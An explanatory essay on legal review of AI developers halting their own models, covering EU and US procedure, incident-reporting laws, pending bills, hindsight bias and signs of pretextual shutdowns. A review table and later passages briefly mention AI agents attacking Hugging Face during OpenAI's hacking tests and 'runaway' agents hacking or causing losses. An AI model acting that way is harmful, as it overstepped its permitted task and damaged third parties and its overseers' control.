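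The company is entitled to reasons and normally gets at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 93 sets no expiry date for the measure.

A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, normally within two months. Filing the case doesn't suspend the decision, though the court can suspend it if the matter is urgent. EU judges usually check complex technical assessments for obvious errors rather than repeating them. They have much more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. A company might therefore get a closer review of the fine for disobeying a recall than of the recall itself. It can probably also challenge a request if refusing can lead to a fine, though it could face the argument that a request isn't a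 decision.

A hospital would have trouble bringing its own case. Someone who isn't the addressee of a decision usually has to show that it affects them directly and individually, which is hard when a recall affects every user of the model. The hospital's practical options would be to support the company's case or to sue the company in a national court over the contract.

### Incident reports and state law

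A report made soon after an incident can help a later reviewer because the company writes it before it knows who will sue. If a developer told customers that it had halted a model over a dangerous fault but reported no incident to the state, a customer could cite the missing report as evidence that the safety reason was a pretext. The omission might be innocent, since many faults that justify a halt don't meet the legal definition of an incident.

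Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches, and it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days, so a developer could halt a model for six days and restore it long before the report was due.

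Utah's HB 286 would also have set a 15-day deadline. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it. The California and New York laws concern safety planning and disclosure, and neither gives a developer immunity for halting its own model.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California and New York laws among the laws the bill targeted. Under that version, a customer could lose an independent state record of the incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan outlined a new version that would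 leave stricter state laws in place.

Other bills would increase developers' liability for leaving a dangerous model on. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the AI Agent Accountability Act in the Senate and Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents. A bank that lost money to a runaway agent could then sue, so a developer would have more to lose by delaying a shutdown.

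### Whether Congress will act

Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and mentioned no amendments. Lieu said on November 9 that Congress could pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. That is possible but unlikely, because the bill would need to leave its committee, pass both chambers and get the president's signature in little more than a month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Congress's main AI effort before the new year as a push to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill.

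The FRONTIER Act was no further along. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By late November, Trahan had not published her revised version. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by January 3, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They may then have a better chance in the House, because Democrats will hold the majority and Lieu will be part of their leadership. Democrats will also control the Senate, but President Trump can still veto any bill they pass.

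## How closely to review, when, and how to detect abuse

Neither bill before Congress would specify how closely a court should review a developer's decision to halt its own AI system. A judge would have to look to past reviews of emergency decisions, and reviewers have treated such decisions very differently.

| Decision-maker and decision | Trigger | Reviewer | Standard | Time to review | Outcome |
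|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops its hacking tests, 2026 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood | None, only seven agreed questions | 5 weeks | A report on the agents, with no finding on the halt |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A government order against foreign users | None | None | No review | The government lifted its order after 18 days |
| The Defense Secretary labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk, 2026 | Fear that it might tamper with Claude | Two federal courts | Limits set by two statutes and, in California, the Constitution | 6 and 7 months | Unlawful in California, upheld in Washington |
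| The London Metal Exchange cancels nickel trades, 2022 | A price surge and looming defaults | English courts | Rationality, fairness, proportionality | 21 months, then 31 on appeal | Upheld |
| The same exchange's preparation, 2018–2022 | The same crisis | Financial Conduct Authority | Regulatory duties | 3 years | A £9.2 million fine |
| New York Mercantile Exchange closes out potato contracts, 1979 | Failed inspections and distorted prices | Federal appeals court | Bad faith | 5 years | One claim dismissed, another sent back for evidence of motive |
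| Comex limits silver trading, 1980 | A price surge | Federal trial judge | Bad faith | 8 years | Judgment for Comex |
| Cambridge health board orders vaccination, 1902 | Smallpox | Supreme Court | A real relation to public health | 3 years | Upheld |
| The army excludes Japanese Americans, 1942 | Fear of sabotage | Supreme Court | Strict in name | 2½ years | Upheld, later repudiated |
| California limits worship, 2020 | Covid-19 | Supreme Court | Broad latitude, in Roberts's opinion | Under a week | Left in place |
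| New York limits worship, 2020 | Covid-19 | Supreme Court | Narrow tailoring | 7 weeks | Blocked |
| The President sends troops to Los Angeles, 2025 | Violent protests | Federal appeals court | Range of honest judgment | 12 days, then 16 months | Allowed at first, then unlawful |

The standard of review predicts the outcome poorly. The potato exchange had the most lenient test in the table but still had to face questions about its governors' motives, and the army passed what was supposed to be the strictest test. How long review takes may matter more to anyone who depends on a system. Courts ruled within weeks only when someone asked them to block or suspend a decision before a full hearing. The table lists only disputes that attracted attention, so it can't show how often emergency decisions are right.

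### What the developer gains and pays

The six-day halt of the booking model shows how the threat of a lawsuit might change a developer's choice. It cost the developer $4 million and its customers $8 million. Suppose the engineers had reasonably estimated a 2 percent chance of $1 billion in harm. The halt would have been right, because the expected harm of $20 million exceeded the total cost of $12 million.

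The developer would expect to bear only part of that harm. If its share is 30 percent, halting saves it $6 million. If it must also compensate its customers in full, halting costs it $12 million, so it keeps the model running. If the law excuses it from covering its customers' losses, halting costs it only its own $4 million, so it halts.

Now suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 percent, which lowers the expected harm to $1 million, and a halt would win the developer $5 million of a rival's business. The developer would gain $5.3 million by halting, only $300,000 of it from avoiding harm. If it pays only its own $4 million cost, it will halt, even though the halt costs $12 million in total and prevents $1 million in expected harm. The $5 million doesn't count in the halt's favor because the rival loses what the developer gains.

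| | 2 percent chance of harm | 0.1 percent chance, and a rival to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $20 million | $1 million |
| Total cost of the halt | $12 million | $12 million |
| Right choice | Halt | Keep running |
| Developer's gain from halting | $6 million | $5.3 million |
| Its choice if it pays the full $12 million | Keep running | Keep running |
| Its choice if it pays only its own $4 million | Halt | Halt |

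Neither rule leads to the right choice in both columns. The figures support excusing a developer from paying for its customers' losses if it halts for an honest and reasonable safety purpose, and making it pay if safety was a pretext.

Such a rule depends on courts being able to tell an honest halt from a pretext. In the example with the rival, the developer profits by $1.3 million from a halt that costs its customers $8 million. A chance of just over 16 percent that it will have to pay those customers would deter it. If the halt brought in $10 million from the rival, the chance would have to be almost 80 percent. But courts will sometimes mistake an honest halt for a pretext. The honest developer gains only $2 million by halting, so it would leave the dangerous model on if it thought the chance of that mistake was above 25 percent. When abuse is very profitable, damages will deter it without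 also deterring honest halts only if judges are fairly good at distinguishing the two.

Liability caps also make an excuse less necessary than the table suggests. If the caps limit the customers' claims to about $530,000, the developer pays about $4.5 million in total and halts in the honest case even if the law doesn't change.

An excuse can even make a developer too willing to halt. A developer's interests match everyone else's when it bears the same share of the harm as of the halt's cost. Here an excused developer pays a third of the cost and bears 30 percent of the harm, so the match is close. If it expected to bear 60 percent of the harm, it would halt once the expected harm passed $6.7 million, although the cost would be justified only above $12 million.

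The model leaves out a lot. Engineers in an emergency must guess both the probability and the size of the harm, and they can restrict a system instead of halting it. The customers' $8 million loss might include harm to a patient who missed a scan, which money can't repair. Customers also adapt. A hospital that can't recover its losses, for example, has more reason to pay for a backup. The calculation helps show whether a rule encourages or discourages halts, but legislatures shouldn't use it to set percentages.

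### Hindsight

If a 2 percent chance of harm justifies a halt, about 98 of every 100 such halts will have prevented nothing. A reviewer who judges by results would condemn almost all of them. Experiments suggest that people find it hard to ignore a result they know, even when the law requires it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford undergraduates to judge a city's precautions at a new drawbridge. The students saw slides and heard about half an hour of testimony recorded by actors. One group heard the testimony as part of a planning meeting and had to decide whether the city should pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

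Two other groups heard nearly the same evidence presented as a trial. In their version, the city hadn't hired anyone, a barge and blocks of ice had lodged under the bridge, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24 percent) voted to hire the operator. In the ordinary trial, 15 of 26 (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. In a third group, the judge also warned the students about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. In that group, 14 of 25 (56 percent) found the city liable, almost the same share as in the ordinary trial.

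The groups were small, and the students decided alone rather than discussing the case as a jury would. A trial may also make people more inclined to assign blame, though students in the trial groups gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood too, which suggests that they saw the risk itself differently. Kamin and Rachlinski thought the warning might have failed because the students only had to imagine other outcomes, while people in earlier, more successful experiments had to state them. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) later reported promising results from an instruction to jurors, so a better warning may still help.

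The flood resembles the case of a developer that leaves a dangerous model on, while a halt over a false alarm is more like a police search that finds nothing. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) in which students and adults called for jury service considered a suit against police officers over a search. They sympathized more with the plaintiff if the search had found nothing, though the result of a search doesn't decide whether it was legal. Jurors might react the same way to a company that shut down a hospital's model over one stolen account.

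Judges resist hindsight bias in some tasks but not others. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a prisoner whom a court had penalized for repeating a hopeless claim. Different groups were told different results of his appeal, then asked which result had been most likely. Of the judges told that the appeals court had upheld the penalty, 82 percent picked that result, compared with only 28 percent of those told that it had thrown the penalty out.

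A later experiment came closer to an ordinary lawsuit. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case but told only some of them the outcome. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, the judges who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often. The participants were young, about 31 on average, but all had some trial experience.

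The results were different for police searches. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports experiments with 900 state and federal judges. Judges who knew what a search had uncovered and those who did not made similar rulings on whether the police had grounds to search, but the knowledge did affect their estimates of what the police were likely to find. One possible explanation is that the law on searches has many detailed rules that make judges work through the facts, while in negligence cases they must answer a broad question about what someone should have foreseen.

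If that explanation is right, reviewers need to ask narrow questions about a halt. In the copied-passwords case, which lasted two hours, they could ask what the logs showed at 11:40, what the engineers could have checked by noon, and which smaller measures staff knew how to use. If they ask "Was the halt reasonable?", they are more likely to start from the stolen account and reason backward.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan also suggested giving an expert witness only the information that the defendant had at the time. A court could give an outside engineer the logs up to 11:40 and ask what she would have done. This couldn't work for a shutdown as famous as Fable 5's, because any qualified engineer would already know what happened, but most halts will be less well known.

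Hindsight bias is a weaker argument for lowering the standard of review. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which auditors expect judges to blame them too readily, so they check companies' accounts more than is worthwhile. In the model, capping damages or making auditors liable only for gross negligence generally doesn't correct this. Developers face a different problem because they can halt too soon or too late. Even so, the result is a reason to try controlling what evidence reviewers see, and when, before giving developers a more lenient test.

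A reviewer should not ignore outcomes entirely. Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, points out that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. One false alarm is only weak evidence of poor judgment by a developer. But suppose a company estimates a 30 percent chance of real danger each time it halts a system, and ten halts in a row prove needless. If its estimates were sound, that would happen less than 3 percent of the time. A judge could reasonably ask what was wrong with the estimates.

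### Review within hours, weeks or years

The six-day halt cost $2 million a day. Anyone who had asked the engineers on Thursday morning why they couldn't restore the model without web browsing might have saved most of the remaining $6 million, but a judge reviewing the halt two years later can only decide who should bear the loss.

In the first hours of a halt, a reviewer can narrow it, arrange an exception for a hospital, or make sure someone calls the customers who haven't read the email about it. The reviewer doesn't have time to find out whether the alarm is real. The reviewer needs the logs behind the alarm, a short statement of the harm the engineers fear, the smaller measures they rejected, and the names of the people who decided. A board member or an outside engineer the company had hired in advance could read all that in an hour.

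Such a reviewer should be slow to order a full restart, because keeping the model off for another day costs $2 million, while restarting it too soon could expose people to the whole $20 million of expected harm. Restoring one safe function is a much easier decision.

After a week or two, the engineers should know more about the cause, and customers can explain how the halt is affecting them. A reviewer can then order a restart, attach conditions to it, or require the company to preserve evidence. The developer should have to justify keeping the system off, because it has the test results. Outsiders can help at this stage too, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

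Even review within a week can come too late for a short halt. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. Congress, a six-day government order could end before the Secretary had to answer the developer's request to reconsider it.

Review after the event takes much longer. Swift and Bright heard the nickel traders' claims 15 months after the exchange cancelled the trades, and ruled five months later. The FCA took about two years from announcing its investigation to imposing the fine, compared with an average of 42 months for the investigations it closed in 2023/24.

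A late reviewer can award compensation, fine a company for poor preparation and tell other companies what the law requires. It also has the best chance of uncovering a motive, because it can demand private messages and question witnesses under oath. But by then people have forgotten details and everyone knows the outcome. A late reviewer should therefore judge each part of a halt separately. An honest decision with a rational basis should be enough for Monday, but from Thursday the company should also have to show that the halt was proportionate.

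### Signs of abuse and the records that expose them

Early reviewers can rarely prove that a company's stated reason for a halt is a pretext, but they can notice the signs and secure the records that a later court will need. An honest company may show any of the signs below, so reviewers should check each one against the innocent explanation.

- The people who decided stood to gain. Contract files and product plans would show whether the halt fell just before a renewal date or the launch of a competing service. Messages would show whether sales staff knew about the halt before the engineers raised the alarm, which is much harder to explain innocently than a convenient date.
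- The company treated similar risks differently. The useful record is a log of every alarm, including those that led to no action, with the engineers' first estimate of its severity. If the company tolerated the same fault for months in another customer's system, it should explain what changed. It may have a good answer, since a fault that spoils a recipe could be deadly in a hospital.
- The company created the emergency. A history of changes to the safeguards would show who weakened them, when, and why. This sign more often points to carelessness than to a plot. Staff at the nickel exchange switched off the price bands, for example, but the FCA did not accuse them of trying to create a crisis.
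- The halt was broader than the danger. A timed list of the options that staff considered would show whether anyone looked at a smaller measure. Test results would show whether that measure worked. If the company had never built one, the breadth of the halt is evidence of poor preparation and says little about motive.
- The company kept extending the halt. Each extension should have its own record of what investigators had learned, which repair was outstanding and who approved the delay. A difficult fault can honestly produce the same reason week after week. Work schedules and changes to the code would show whether anyone was trying to fix it.
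- Records are missing. Customers' own logs, the cloud provider's records and messages to regulators may fill the gap, and deletion logs may show who removed a file. A clerk's mistake can look like a cover-up until someone checks them.

American law gives customers only limited help when a developer's records are missing. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can't tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the developer unless it meant to deprive the other side of them. A contract could solve part of the problem by requiring the developer to deposit a sealed copy of its logs with a third party on the day of a halt.

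One sign of abuse should usually be enough to justify examining the company's records, but not to find against the company. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 halts are pretexts, and that 80 percent of the pretexts and 20 percent of the honest halts fall suspiciously close to a contract renewal. Then 40 pretexts and 190 honest halts have the suspicious timing, so a halt with that timing has only a 17 percent chance of being a pretext. A second, unrelated sign with the same percentages would raise the chance to 46 percent.

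Judges often get this kind of problem wrong. Guthrie and colleagues gave judges a case in which a barrel broke loose at a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly once in every 1,000 times. A carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90 percent of the time, and a properly secured one 1 percent of the time. The chance that carelessness had caused the accident was only about 8 percent, because nearly all barrels were properly secured. About 40 percent of the judges chose the correct range, and about as many put the chance above 75 percent. A judge who sees a sales manager's cheerful email about a halt could make the same mistake and overestimate the chance of abuse.

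### Objections to deference and to close review

When reviewers defer to a developer, they rely on evidence the developer produced. A company that knows the warning signs of abuse can assemble a file that contains none of them. Even a strict test is little use if nobody checks the file, as *Korematsu* showed.

A reviewer can reduce the danger by deferring to the decision without accepting the company's account of the facts. The reviewer would let Monday's halt stand if a sensible engineer could have ordered it, but would check the logs first and give no latitude to a developer that couldn't produce them. Logs that servers record automatically are harder to tailor than meeting minutes. This is only a partial answer, because executives can agree on a bad motive without recording it, so a company whose system has a real fault and that has a hidden reason to exploit it will sometimes escape detection.

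Close review poses a different risk, because it can make engineers wait for certainty before halting a system, while the harm occurs. Nobody can count the halts that came too late for this reason, so legislators might never notice this effect of their rule.

This objection is strong against close review of the first hours, but weak against close review of what follows. A reviewer can give a developer latitude for halting a model on Monday and still require it to explain why the model was off on Saturday. Strict questions about preparation could even encourage prompt halts, because a company that has practiced restarting loses less by stopping.

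We also don't know how much developers fear these lawsuits. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 gave customers little to sue over, so they don't settle the question. An engineer in the middle of an emergency may not distinguish between a suit over the halt itself and a suit over how long it lasted. A contract could make the distinction clear by stating that the developer owes customers nothing for the first 48 hours of an honest halt.
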